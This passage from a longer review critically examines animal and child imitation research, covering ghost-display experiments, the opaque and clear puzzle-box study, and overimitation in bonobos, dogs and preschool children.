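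Tennie and colleagues did find such a difference in a 2006 experiment with a swing door that could be pushed or pulled open. Two-year-olds matched the direction whether or not they saw someone open the door, but the apes matched it in neither case. We can learn little from this about whether apes prefer to copy actions or results, since they copied nothing even with a live demonstrator. The experimenters had also put glass or mesh between the apes and the demonstrator, which may have mattered.

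Perhaps the choice of device explains much of the disagreement. *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes* (Tennie, Greve and colleagues, 2010) suggests that copying appears only within a certain range of difficulty. An ape can ignore the demonstration and open a very easy box in its own way, while a demonstration doesn't help enough if the box is too hard. The researchers therefore used two sets of four puzzle boxes. Each two-year-old got one set, while most of the apes got both. In one condition, the observers saw only the end result. The children copied actions, goals and results from the first trial. The apes showed some copying, but only when their performance was averaged across trials. An experiment with one box and a few animals could easily miss this effect.

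### Squirrel monkeys and macaques

The clearest failure to learn from a ghost display comes from squirrel monkeys. Hopper, Holmes and colleagues tested them with a smaller Slide-box containing a mealworm. In two groups, a trained monkey pushed the door either left or right. About two thirds of the monkeys who watched learned to open it, and they pushed significantly more often in the direction they had seen. Eight other monkeys watched the door move on a fishing line, and none of them opened the box.

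However, the eight monkeys were alone, and the experimenters had moved them from their home cage to a smaller one. Without any demonstration, 54% of a group of 13 monkeys that stayed together opened the box, as did 28% of monkeys tested in pairs. Company apparently helped these monkeys more than the ghost display did, although the group of 13 was also younger on average. The experimenters didn't test any monkeys alone without a demonstration, so we can't tell whether the ghost display helped a little, did nothing or frightened them.

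Hopper and colleagues think the squirrel monkeys in the live groups probably learned by reproducing the door's movement, which is a form of emulation rather than imitation, while the presence of others encouraged them to try. That is plausible, but the ghost display settled little, because the researchers had planned it as a test of emulation and still preferred emulation as the explanation after all eight animals failed.

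Results for rhesus macaques conflict. In 2004, Francys Subiaul and colleagues found that two macaques could learn the order in which to touch a set of pictures by watching an expert monkey, but not by watching the screen run through the order by itself. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* (Ferrucci, Nougaret and Genovesio, 2019) reports that three macaques did learn from a computer's choices in a different task. They saw five pairs of objects on a touchscreen, and one object in each pair brought a reward. The monkey being tested, a person or the computer made the first choice for each pair, and the monkey could use what it had learned when it saw the same pairs again.

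Random choices would have been right 50% of the time. The three monkeys scored between 80% and 92% after making the first choices themselves, between 71% and 86% after watching a person, and between 63% and 75% after watching the computer. All of these scores were well above chance. After watching the computer, two of the monkeys did significantly worse than after choosing for themselves, and one of these two also did worse than after watching a person.

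Ferrucci and colleagues point out two important differences from the 2004 experiment. The computer used the monkey's own screen, directly in front of it, rather than a screen in an empty chamber next door. The monkey also got the reward when the computer chose correctly, whereas in the earlier experiment the monkeys saw and heard signals of success but received nothing.

The second difference makes the success easier to explain and less relevant to emulation. A macaque that gets a reward whenever a particular object lights up can learn the object's value by ordinary reward learning, without treating the computer as a demonstrator. Such learning can't fully explain the result, because two of the monkeys learned better from the computer's mistakes than from its correct choices, perhaps because they tended to try the object that the computer had left alone. But the monkeys learned which object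 to choose, and did not have to make anything move in the way they had seen.

### Why might an observer fail?

The simplest explanation is that the observer needs to see actions. It may be imitating, in which case a display with no one acting gives it nothing to copy. Or seeing an action may help it understand the result. Whiten and van de Waal favour this second explanation for more elaborate devices, because an ape may more easily understand what the stick does to the block if it sees a hand push the stick. The ape would then be learning about results, and might still use its own movements to produce them.

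There is some evidence that chimpanzees register the actions themselves. Whiten and van de Waal describe a young chimpanzee that watched an older one crack nuts and made hammering movements, sometimes almost in time with the older one's. The young one had no hammer or nut, so it could not have been trying to reproduce a result. But this is one animal, and its behaviour does not show that chimpanzees need to see an action to learn how a device works.

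Another possibility is that the observer needs someone whose goal it can infer. When a chimpanzee opens a door and takes a grape, its goal is obvious, but a door that opens by itself has no obvious purpose. Subiaul and colleagues had suggested that children get around this by treating the moving object as if it were alive and wanted something. Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford (2011), in *The Ghosts in the Computer*, tested this with four-year-olds, who had to touch three pictures on a screen in the right order and would succeed one time in six by guessing.

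In the first experiment, the children practised the task with other pictures before the computer showed them a new order by flashing a border around each picture in turn. Some children heard beforehand that the computer was alive and liked to be tickled, others that it needed power, and others only that they should watch it. Between 43% and 50% of the children in these groups got the order right on their first attempt, compared with 57% to 69% after watching a person, but the difference was not significant. In every group, the children attributed some agency to the computer when they answered a questionnaire, but those who attributed more did not learn significantly better.

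The second experiment left out the practice. The children still attributed agency to the computer, but only 5% to 11% got the order right, no better than guessing. In a third experiment, also without practice, 65% succeeded after watching a person touch the pictures. When the border flashed around a different picture from the one the person touched, 35% succeeded.

These results suggest that seeing the computer as an agent is not enough for learning from it. They are weaker evidence on whether it helps, because the groups were small and the questionnaire was rough. Practice clearly mattered more. Subiaul and colleagues suggest that children without practice did not understand what the border meant. A child already knows what it means when someone touches a picture, but has to learn that a flashing border is an instruction to touch the picture. An ape watching a stick move by itself could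 face the same problem, since the display doesn't show how the ape could make the stick move that way.

Ghost displays may also work less well when the observer is alone. Tennie and colleagues noticed that in the 2008 Slide-box study, chimpanzees matched the ghost display only when another chimpanzee was in the room. They proposed that company makes the observer more confident or more interested, and that a companion who wants the food would help more. They therefore included one in the floating peanut experiment.

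But chimpanzees can learn to open the Slide-box without a companion in the room. In the 2012 study, Hopper and colleagues showed 24 chimpanzees, each apart from its group, a four-minute video of an unfamiliar chimpanzee pushing the door. Twenty of them opened the box, compared with six of the 12 that had seen nothing, a significant difference. Only 13 of the 20 pushed the door in the direction they had seen on their first attempt, which could be chance, although chimpanzees shown opposite directions did differ when the researchers counted all their responses. A live companion may matter more for copying the direction immediately, but the live and video groups came from different studies and the difference between them was not significant.

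Finally, an observer might watch a ghost display with interest and then remember it badly. Howard, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Social Models Enhance Apes' Memory for Novel Events*, showed five chimpanzees and two gorillas videos in which either a human hand or a mechanical claw built a tower of three blocks. The claw avoided showing objects that move by themselves, which may look physically impossible and confuse the observer. The apes then saw pictures of the tower they had watched and a new one. Animals usually look longer at what is new, so looking longer at the new tower suggests that they remember the old one.

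All seven apes looked longer at the new tower after watching the hand, but only four did so after watching the claw. They had watched both videos for about the same time, so Howard and colleagues conclude that a social model improves memory, not just attention.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Only three apes behaved differently in the two conditions, and three such differences would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. The researchers' analysis of looking times also found no significant interaction between the type of builder and the preference for the new tower. Clear evidence of memory in one condition and unclear evidence in the other does not establish that memory was better in the first. The apes also did not have to build anything, so the experiment did not test whether better memory would lead to more copying.

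### What a success or a failure shows

If observers match a ghost display more often than a suitable control group does, they can learn from the result without seeing the action. The children and chimpanzees with the sliding door provide evidence of emulation in this way. A child who can learn from the door alone may still copy the hand when there is one. Observers can also succeed without inferring a goal, since they might only have learned which way the door goes.

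A failure to learn from a ghost display shows much less. When observers learn from a live demonstrator but not from a ghost display, we can conclude only that something about the demonstrator mattered. The demonstrator's movement, visible goal or company may have helped, or the demonstrator may have made the event easier to understand or remember. When observers fail in both conditions, as the apes did with the swing door, the device may be unsuitable.

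Experimenters can narrow this down by keeping a companion in the ghost condition and letting it take the food, so that the two conditions differ as little as possible apart from the demonstrator's movement. Even then, observers might do better after the live demonstration because seeing the demonstrator move helps them learn about the object. Showing imitation would still require a two-action task in which both live demonstrations move the door in exactly the same way.

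## The opaque and the clear puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, kept the demonstrator that a ghost display removes, added steps that achieved nothing, and varied whether the observer could see that they were useless. Two years later, Lyons, Young and Keil called what the children did in this experiment overimitation.

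### A box with a false ceiling

Horner and Whiten built two plastic boxes about 20 centimetres across, identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. A bolt covered a hole in the top, and a barrier beneath the hole stopped anything pushed through it. A small door covered a second hole in the front, and behind it a tube sloped down to the reward. The tool was an aluminium rod 22 centimetres long.

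A person demonstrated the same routine on both boxes:

1. strike one end of the bolt three times with the rod
2. push or drag the bolt out of the way
3. put the rod into the top hole, where it hits the barrier
4. lift the door or slide it aside
5. put the rod into the front hole and draw out the reward.

Only the last two steps are necessary. Someone watching the opaque box can't know this, because the rod disappears into the top and might be releasing something. Someone watching the clear box can see the rod stop at the barrier without reaching the tube. The tube was black in both boxes and the researchers wrapped the food in black plastic, so the clear walls did not reveal where the food was.

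The 12 chimpanzees were wild-born, aged two to six, and lived at the Ngamba Island sanctuary. Each sat beside the demonstrator or on the demonstrator's lap, watched three demonstrations and then had a turn. It saw one more demonstration before each of its next two turns. A turn lasted five minutes or until the chimpanzee got the food. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, the chimpanzee went through the same sequence with the other box. Six chimpanzees began with the opaque box and six with the clear one. The demonstrator pushed the bolt and lifted the door for three chimpanzees in each group, and dragged the bolt and slid the door for the other three, so the experiment also included a two-action task.

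The 16 children were between three years five months and four years eleven months old. Eight began with the opaque box and eight with the clear one. The reward was a sticker that the rod picked up with Velcro. In a pilot study, other children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, and were eager to show how well they could do it. Horner and Whiten tried to remove that pressure. The experimenter told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, said she would not be able to see, and left the room. A hidden camera recorded what the child did.

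The main measure was the share of rod insertions that went into the useless hole:

T / (T + F)

Here T is the number of insertions at the top and F the number at the front. The medians were:

| Observers | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

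All six chimpanzees that began with the opaque box directed a smaller share of their actions at the top hole when the box was clear. (The test statistic is the largest possible for six animals, which requires all six to change in the same direction.) The chimpanzees had just been poking the rod into that hole and had watched the person do it again, so they still knew how to do it when they began doing it less.

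On each group's first box, before it had learned anything from the other one, the median was 59% for the opaque box and 0% for the clear box, a significant difference. The difference appeared from the first turn, before any chimpanzee could have discovered by trial and error that the top hole was useless.

Whether the box was opaque or clear made no detectable difference to how the children behaved. They made between two and four useless insertions for every useful one, and the three-year-olds behaved much like the four-year-olds. They also nearly always handled the bolt and door as the demonstrator had. They typically put both back before calling the experimenter, leaving no sign of what they had done. Whiten, Allan and colleagues later found that most visitors to Edinburgh Zoo, including adults, also copied the useless steps on a puzzle box they thought was an exhibit.

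The measure is better for comparing the two boxes within a species than for comparing species, because it also depends on how easily the reward comes out. Velcro made that easy for the children, whereas three chimpanzees mashed the food into the bottom of the tube and couldn't lever it out. An observer that makes one insertion at the top and then needs nine at the front to get the reward scores 10%, while one that needs only one at the front scores 50%, although both have copied the useless step once. But the difficulty of getting the reward out can't explain why the chimpanzees' share of top insertions fell so far when only the walls changed from opaque to clear.

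### What the chimpanzees understood

Horner and Whiten's explanation requires chimpanzees to know that a tool must touch food to move it, and that even a transparent barrier prevents contact. The researchers tested the same 12 chimpanzees for both kinds of knowledge. A week after the puzzle-box experiment, they gave each animal ten choices between two rakes, only one of which would touch the food when pulled. The median score was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

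After another week, each chimpanzee chose eight times between two boxes with a rake in front of each. In one box, transparent panels blocked the way to the food. The median score was 75%. Scores did not improve over either series, so the chimpanzees had probably not learned the answers during the tests.

These results make it harder to argue that the chimpanzees could not have understood what the clear walls revealed, but they do not show that the chimpanzees used this understanding at the puzzle box, where the food was out of sight. The chimpanzees could also see a tube leading from the front hole through the clear walls, and perhaps they went to that hole because it gave them something to reach into. The children did not take the control tests. Horner and Whiten relied on earlier research showing that children of this age can tell which physical changes to a device matter, so the children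 probably did not make the useless insertions out of ignorance.

### Only six animals switched

Only the six chimpanzees that began with the opaque box switched from copying the useless step to leaving it out. The other six, which began with the clear box, continued to favour the front hole when they moved to the opaque one. Horner and Whiten suggest that these chimpanzees remembered what was inside. Ordinary reward learning could also explain the result, since by then the front hole had led to food and the top hole had not.

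With a sample this small, even the apparent lack of change is uncertain. Three of the six animals used the top hole more when the box was opaque, and the other three did not change. Three changes are too few for a statistically significant result, however large they are.

The demonstrator was human for both species, so only the children watched a member of their own species. *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?* (Clay and Tennie, 2018) cites a review of 23 studies comparing chimpanzees and people, in which Christophe Boesch concluded that human demonstrators did not seem to account for the differences between the species. In this experiment, the chimpanzees followed the person's useless steps with the opaque box, so a general reluctance to copy people can't explain why they ignored those steps with the clear one.

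Clay and Tennie also raise a more serious objection, that the experiment may not have tested imitation. The chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks, so they needed to learn only where to put the rod. The same goes for the children's insertions. How the chimpanzees opened the door is not clear evidence of imitation either. Those that had watched the person lift the door did the same in a median of 96% of their own openings, while those that had watched the person slide it lifted it in a median of 33%. But they may have copied how the door moved rather than what the person did, since lifting and sliding move the door differently and chimpanzees have sometimes matched a door's movement after a ghost display.

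The chimpanzees did not copy how the person removed the bolt. Most of them left it in place after finding that the rod fitted through a gap behind it. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that young chimpanzees drop a step when they can see that it is useless, but weaker evidence that they imitate when they can't see this.

### Bonobos and a box that would not open

*How not to find over-imitation in animals* (Allen and Andrews, 2024) describes the hypothesis that children's spontaneous overimitation explains the differences between human and animal cultures. If it is right, other animals should overimitate rarely or not at all. Clay and Tennie tested this prediction with movements that had no physical effect, so that an observer could not match them just by putting a tool in the right place.

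Their observers were 46 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 53 children aged three to five in Birmingham. The demonstrator performed one of two pairs of actions on a small wooden box:

- rubbing the top with the back of the hand, then rotating the wrist in the air
- tracing a cross on the top with a finger, then running the finger round the groove where the box opened.

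The demonstrator then opened the box and gave the observer the reward, a piece of apple for a bonobo or a sticker for a child. After three demonstrations, the observer had up to two minutes with a replica that did not open. This gave observers time to try something else after the obvious methods failed.

Twenty-one of the 27 children who saw the first pair copied at least one of the actions, as did 21 of the 26 who saw the second. Fifteen of these 53 children copied both actions. Another 19 children saw the box opened without these actions, and none performed any of them. No bonobo copied anything. The bonobos pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten of them gave it back to the experimenter, possibly to ask for help.

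Forty-six bonobos is a large sample for an experiment with apes. If one bonobo in 15 copied in this situation, a group of that size would have about a 96% chance of including at least one that copied. The species difference is therefore hard to attribute to chance.

But the bonobos' failure to copy is harder to interpret than the chimpanzees' choice at the clear box, because the chimpanzees had shown that they could perform the useless step. Rotating a wrist in the air was probably new to the bonobos. Clay had seen bonobos at this sanctuary make tracing movements like those in the second pair, so they were capable of those. Clay and Tennie leave open whether the bonobos were unable to copy, unwilling or both. They also acknowledge that the demonstrator's presence during the test may have encouraged the children to copy. An earlier study by Nielsen and Susianto found no overimitation in orangutans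 either.

### A lever that dogs stopped using

The results for dogs are less clear. Johnston, Holden and Santos (2017), in *Exploring the evolutionary origins of overimitation*, gave dogs and dingoes a puzzle box that opened with a lid and also had a lever that did nothing. According to Yale Scientific, a person used both the lid and the lever three times at the start of each test, and the animal then had four tries. On the first try, 75% of the dogs and 54% of the dingoes used both. Over the four tries, the animals used the lever less often and opened the box more often.

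Johnston and colleagues conclude that neither species overimitates. The animals gradually dropped the useless step, which children tend not to do, and two further experiments suggested that they had been exploring the box for themselves. Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018) object in *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* that most of the dogs copied the useless step at first, and that about half the animals were still using the lever after four tries.

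Huber and colleagues also point out that a dog watching from a metre away cannot know that a lever on a box does nothing. This is a fair criticism of the design, but it weakens their argument for overimitation. If the dogs could not tell that the lever was useless, they were doing what the chimpanzees did with the opaque box.

### Coloured dots on a wall

Huber's team therefore designed a useless action with no physical connection to the food. The dog's caregiver crawled to a wall and touched a blue dot and then a yellow dot with their nose, then went to a sliding door 130 centimetres away, nosed it open and showed the dog a piece of sausage. After a single demonstration, the dog had a minute to do as it liked. The team tested 60 dogs in four groups of 15. One group saw the dots touched before the door was opened, another saw the reverse order, a third saw only the dots touched and the fourth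 saw only the door opened.

Of the 45 dogs that saw the caregiver touch the dots, 22 touched at least one, compared with two of the 15 that saw only the door. But few dogs copied the demonstration closely. Eleven touched both dots, three of them in the right order, and two reproduced the whole routine exactly. Huber and colleagues accept that enhancement is enough to explain what most of the dogs did.

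The result is also weaker if overimitation means copying a useless action along with a useful one. Only six of the 30 dogs that saw both actions touched a dot and opened the door, compared with two of the 30 that saw just one action, and the difference was not significant. Eight of the 15 dogs that saw only the dots touched one, so dogs were often interested in the dots even when the caregiver had not shown them any food behind the door.

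The team suspected that dogs copied because of their bond with the caregiver. When an unfamiliar experimenter gave the same demonstrations to 60 new dogs, only eight of the 45 that saw the useless action touched a dot, and none touched both. This fits the team's suspicion, but the single stranger they used may have differed from the caregivers in other ways.

*Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver* (Mackie and Huber, 2024) tested whether the dogs were confused about what produced the reward. In a new task, the caregiver stepped into an open box, took the lid off a bucket to show a ball, and stepped into the box again. Twenty-five dogs had already tried both actions and could have learned that only the bucket gave them the ball. Another 28 had no such experience, and a control group of 28 had neither experience nor a demonstration. Over four trials, Mackie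 and Huber scored the dogs from zero for not approaching the box to four for stepping in with all their paws, with separate scores for before and after they got the ball.

Before getting the ball, the inexperienced dogs went to the box an average of 1.18 times, the experienced dogs 0.79 times and the control dogs 0.60 times. Afterwards, the averages were 0.22, 0.52 and 0.07. Experience seems to have changed when the dogs went to the box more than how often. Mackie and Huber conclude that some early copying came from confusion, but that an experienced dog that already had the ball must have had another reason, perhaps a social one.

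That seems reasonable, but the effect was small. A dog scored a point just for walking up to the box. Dogs that had seen a demonstration put a paw inside on 28 of 424 scoring opportunities, compared with 6 of 224 for the control dogs. The scoring also exaggerated the difference between the groups in the period after a dog got the ball, because dogs that never got it scored zero for that period, and the control dogs got it less often. Counting only the trials in which a dog got the ball, the average scores for that period are 0.32 for the inexperienced dogs, 0.63 for the experienced dogs and 0.16 for the control dogs.

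*Watched or not* (Mackie, Trehorel and Huber, 2025) used the dots again, with the caregiver either watching the dog during its turn or facing the wall. Whether the caregiver watched had no detectable effect on whether dogs copied the useless action. Twenty-four of 63 dogs touched a dot at least once in four trials, but only seven did so in more than one trial. In 29 trials a dog both touched a dot and got the food, and in 22 of these it touched the dot after eating. The paper compared this with an even split, which would be the right baseline only if the dogs had as much time before eating as after. A dog that found the food quickly had most of the minute left to go to the dots.

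Huber and colleagues contrast their dogs with the great apes, which they say did not copy useless actions at all. This is too strong for the chimpanzees, because a median of 6% among six animals means that at least three still put the rod into the top of the clear box. Some dogs copied a useless action only once they had the reward. If apes do this too, neither ape experiment could have detected it, because Horner and Whiten ended a turn as soon as the chimpanzee had its food, and Clay and Tennie's replica never opened.

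There is still no good evidence that another species copies visibly useless steps as often or as persistently as children do. Other animals may sometimes copy such steps, though, especially when the step doesn't delay a reward.

### Useless habits with no reward to delay

The chimpanzees at Chimfunshi that wore grass in their ears or rectums were not overimitating in the strict sense, because the useless act was not part of a useful routine. It also didn't delay a reward, so a chimpanzee that takes up such a habit might still skip an unnecessary step when trying to get a peanut.

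Three rescued chimpanzees joined the group in December 2023, and by the following April one of them, a young female called Aimée-Love, was wearing grass in her ear too. Of the three, she had the closest ties to the residents. But she is only one animal, and she may have spent time with the others for reasons unrelated to the grass. Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention similar fads in other species, such as orcas that carry dead salmon on their heads.

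The researchers suggest that sharing such habits might help chimpanzees bond or gain acceptance in a new group. If so, chimpanzees that adopt a habit should get something in return, such as more grooming. The researchers have not yet tested this. They say that well-fed sanctuary chimpanzees may also have a general tendency to copy one another and little need to copy only useful behavior.

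## Why children copy useless actions

The children in Horner and Whiten's experiment kept pushing a rod into the top of a clear box, although they could see that it did nothing there. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for such copying. Applied to the girl who taps twice on the lid before she slides the bolt, they are:

- *causal misreading*: she believes that the taps help to open the box
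- *norm learning*: she knows that the taps don't open anything, but thinks they belong to the proper way of doing it
- *affiliation*: she wants to be like the woman who tapped, or wants the woman to like her
- *reasonable inference*: she is unsure what the taps do, but guesses that a woman who knows the box had a reason for them.

The girl taps in every case, so experimenters can't find out why by counting taps. In *Why do children overimitate?*, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) suggest also watching how children react when someone else leaves out the useless step. A child who mistakenly thought the step helped open the box should stop caring about it once she sees the box open without it, while a child who has learned the step as a rule should still object.

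Causal misreading and reasonable inference explain the girl's copying by what she believes, and they require no motive beyond her wish for the toy. Affiliation explains it by what she wants, and norm learning involves both, because she has to believe there is a rule and be willing to follow it.

### The feather and the turtle

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) made the best-known case for causal misreading in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. They proposed that children who see an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically treat all the adult's actions as causes of the result. This would usually help children, since they live among devices whose workings they can't see. But it would also make overimitation hard to avoid, even for a child with good reasons to skip the useless step.

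The researchers therefore gave children such reasons. They trained 63 children aged three to five with eight simple transparent containers, each with a toy dinosaur inside. For example, the experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather and then unscrewed the lid. He asked the child which action had been necessary and which had been silly, praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, using both necessary and useless steps. He told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room. Each child had a turn with two of three such objects.

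Another 62 children had the same training but did not see anyone open the new objects. Few of them operated the useless parts. Among children who had watched the experimenter, the odds of operating them were 147 times as high for one object, 22 times as high for the second and five times as high for the third. Children who had been best at spotting silly actions copied just as often as the rest.

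The experimenter then told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. He pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready. For two of the three objects, children did not use the useless part significantly less than before. For the third they used it less, but still four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. In a further experiment, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what was necessary. The warning did not significantly reduce copying.

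The researchers did find one limit to this copying. The same 29 children saw the experimenter perform a useless action on one half of an object and a useful action on the other half. The children often copied the useless action when a connector joined the halves, but when there was a gap instead, they performed it no more often than a group that had seen no demonstration. The researchers take this as evidence that children copied only what could conceivably have had a mechanical effect.

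Lyons, Keil and three colleagues tested the idea further in 2011. Keupp and colleagues report that children kept copying at high rates in a competition where the useless steps wasted time and could lose them the game. Children in the 2011 experiments were also less inclined to copy a useless action that the adult did not seem to do on purpose.

These experiments are good evidence that pleasing a watching adult isn't the only reason children copy useless steps, but weaker evidence that the children couldn't help believing the steps did something. Only 29 children were warned, and they were divided between two objects, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of the warning. Children who saw no demonstration are also a poor comparison. A child who opens an object without touching a useless part has shown that she can find a short solution, but not that she could tell the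 part did nothing after watching an adult use it.

The children did not copy every detail, either. One object had a basket that the experimenter rotated for no purpose, sometimes using an awkwardly placed handle. Of the children who saw him use that handle and copied the rotation, 78% found an easier way to rotate the basket. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children register the sequence of changes in the object more than the exact movements, which is closer to emulation than to imitation. A child who mainly wanted to act like the experimenter would presumably have used the same handle.

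### How much an adult's action should count

Adults who know what they are doing seldom waste effort, so a child may also conclude that a strange step matters. Bayes' rule, which gives how much new evidence should change a belief, shows how confident this reasoning could make her.

Suppose the girl starts out thinking there is a probability of 0.2 that the taps are necessary. She assumes that an expert always performs a necessary step, and performs an unnecessary one 5% of the time. After she sees an expert tap, the probability that the taps are necessary is

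(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

Now suppose the box is clear and she can see that nothing connects the lid to the bolt. This lowers her starting probability to 0.01, and the same demonstration raises it to only

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.17

A learner who reasoned this way would think the taps were necessary on an opaque box but doubt it on a clear one. The chimpanzees did roughly this, copying the useless step only on the opaque box. The girl would think the taps on the clear box were probably necessary only if she assumed that experts perform unnecessary steps no more than about 1% of the time.

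So trust in experts does not by itself make causal misreading likely when a child can see that a step is useless. Anyone who defends the causal account must explain why what she sees has so little effect on her beliefs. Lyons and colleagues argue that the adult's action changes those beliefs automatically. Alternatively, a box that looks simple to an adult may not be simple to her, so her starting probability never falls to 0.01. In support of this, *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) cites evidence that children make mistakes about which actions matter even with very simple objects.

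In the dinosaur training, the experimenter used a useless step on seven of the eight containers. A child who judged him by that record would expect him to perform an unnecessary step about 88% of the time. If she first thought there was a 0.2 probability that a step on the new device was necessary, seeing him perform it should raise that probability only to 0.22. Reasonable inference therefore can't easily explain why trained children copied as much as they did, unless they thought that his behaviour with jars told them little about an unfamiliar device.

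However, a child can copy a step even if she thinks it is probably unnecessary. If the probability that the taps are needed is 0.17, tapping is worthwhile when failing to get the toy would be more than about six times as bad for her as the effort of tapping, and two taps take almost no effort. This could explain much of the copying on a first attempt, but not why a child would keep tapping after she had seen the box open without it.

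Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, tested whether preschool children weigh evidence in something like this way. An adult showed each child a toy that played music and performed five sequences of three actions on it, such as rolling, shaking and knocking. In the first experiment she said that she didn't know how the toy worked. The researchers controlled the music remotely, and varied which sequences seemed to produce it. In a second experiment, the adult said that she knew the toy and would show the child how it worked. There were 27 children in each group, and they did the following on their first attempt:

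| What the child saw | All three actions | Last two only | Last one only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sequence always worked, others failed | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Any sequence ending in a certain pair worked, others failed | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Every sequence worked | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| As in the second row, but the adult knew the toy | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The seven children who performed only the last two actions had never seen that pair on its own. They must have noticed that the first action could vary without affecting the music. If children automatically treated every action in a successful sequence as necessary, none should have left the first one out.

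When the adult knew the toy, none of the children used the shorter version. This is also reasonable, because an expert who knew that two actions were enough would have no reason to keep showing three. Buchsbaum and colleagues built a more elaborate version of the Bayesian calculation, in which learners expect an effect to have few causes and expect adults not to waste actions. Its predictions correlated closely with the children's behavior, but the correlations are based on only a few proportions.

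The increase in full copying, from 10 children to 14, could easily be due to chance. The disappearance of the shorter version is a clearer result. The researchers also tested the two groups in separate experiments, rather than randomly assigning children to the ignorant or the knowledgeable adult.

The toy had no visible mechanism, so the children could not see whether an action was useless. In *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) use "overimitation" only for copying actions that the observer can tell are useless. They regard copying on an opaque device as ordinary learning about objects. By that definition, Buchsbaum's team tested the reasoning that might lead to overimitation, not overimitation itself.

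Other evidence fits the idea that uncertainty encourages copying. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) found that children copied more if the tool had been useful before or if they had already failed at the task. Both experiences give a child reason to think the adult knows something she doesn't. But *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* (Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues, 2018) varied whether children could see the mechanism and how much the demonstrator knew, and found that these factors affected copying only at ages six and seven. If preschoolers routinely reasoned in the way Buchsbaum's model describes, one would expect younger children to respond too.

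### Switching on a lamp with the head

In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported that even infants take an adult's reasons into account. In their study, 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead, either with her hands free or while using them to hold a blanket around herself. About two thirds of the infants copied the head movement when her hands were free, compared with about a fifth when they were occupied.

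The researchers called this *rational imitation*. A woman holding a blanket has an obvious reason to use her head instead of her hands, but if her hands are free, using her head may matter in some way. An infant who reasons like this copies the odd movement only when nothing else explains it.

Later experimenters proposed simpler explanations. Markus Paulus and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the woman with free hands rested them on the table, which is how an infant steadies itself when it leans forward. The infants could match that posture more easily than the posture of a woman wrapped in a blanket. The team tested 95 infants in five conditions and concluded that this match mattered more than whether the action looked sensible. In 2012 Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested that the blanket distracted infants from what the woman did with her head. When they changed how noticeable the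 surroundings were, they got the opposite of the result expected from rational imitation.

*Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) used a task that avoids the objection about posture. An adult used a particular action to move a toy animal to its destination, either with a barrier blocking the simpler route or with no barrier. Infants copied the action more when no barrier had forced the adult to use it. The barrier might have distracted them, so the experiment does not settle the question, but it makes it harder to explain all such findings by how infants support themselves at a table.

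Pressing a lamp with one's head also differs from tapping a box before opening it, because the head press, though inefficient, does turn on the lamp. Hoehl and colleagues therefore treat such copying as related to overimitation but distinct from it, while noting that children who do one tend to do the other. The lamp experiments suggest that infants copy selectively, but they are uncertain evidence that infants do so by thinking about reasons. They also don't explain why older children copy steps that have no effect.

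### A puppet that leaves out the step

Ben Kenward and colleagues argued in 2011 that norm learning explains overimitation better than distorted causal beliefs do. They asked five-year-olds beforehand whether they would perform the useless action and why. Marsh and colleagues report that only 10% gave a causal reason and the other 90% could not justify the action. This counts against the idea that the children had a firm but mistaken belief about what the action did. However, children who can't explain an action may not have a rule in mind either. The analysis also included only children who went on to copy, so it could not show whether those who left the action out thought about it differently.

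In 2012 Kenward found that children criticised a third party who omitted the useless action. Keupp and colleagues developed this into a test that distinguishes more clearly between the accounts. They gave 95 children, aged three or five, three simple games. In one, the experimenter turned a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. She presented this to half the children as a way of ringing the bell. The others first saw that the bell could ring, then heard her announce that she was going to "dax" before she performed the whole sequence. The invented word was meant to make the sequence seem like an activity with its own rules.

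Each child took a turn while the experimenter looked away. A puppet then played twice, once turning the clock hand and once leaving it alone, and the bell rang both times. Finally the child had another turn.

On the first turn, every child copied a useless step in at least one game. On the second turn all but one still did, although they had just seen the puppet succeed without it. The overall rate of copying fell, so some children may have been unsure at first what the step did. But misunderstanding the step can't explain why others kept turning the clock hand after seeing the bell ring without it.

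Children protested in 29% of the puppet's turns without the useless step, and hardly ever when the puppet included it. About half of them protested at least once, mostly by saying what the puppet should or must do. Children in the "dax" group protested more, even when the researchers counted only protests made after the bell had rung. When asked whether the puppet had played correctly, five-year-olds identified the turn without the useless step as the mistake more often than chance, but three-year-olds did not.

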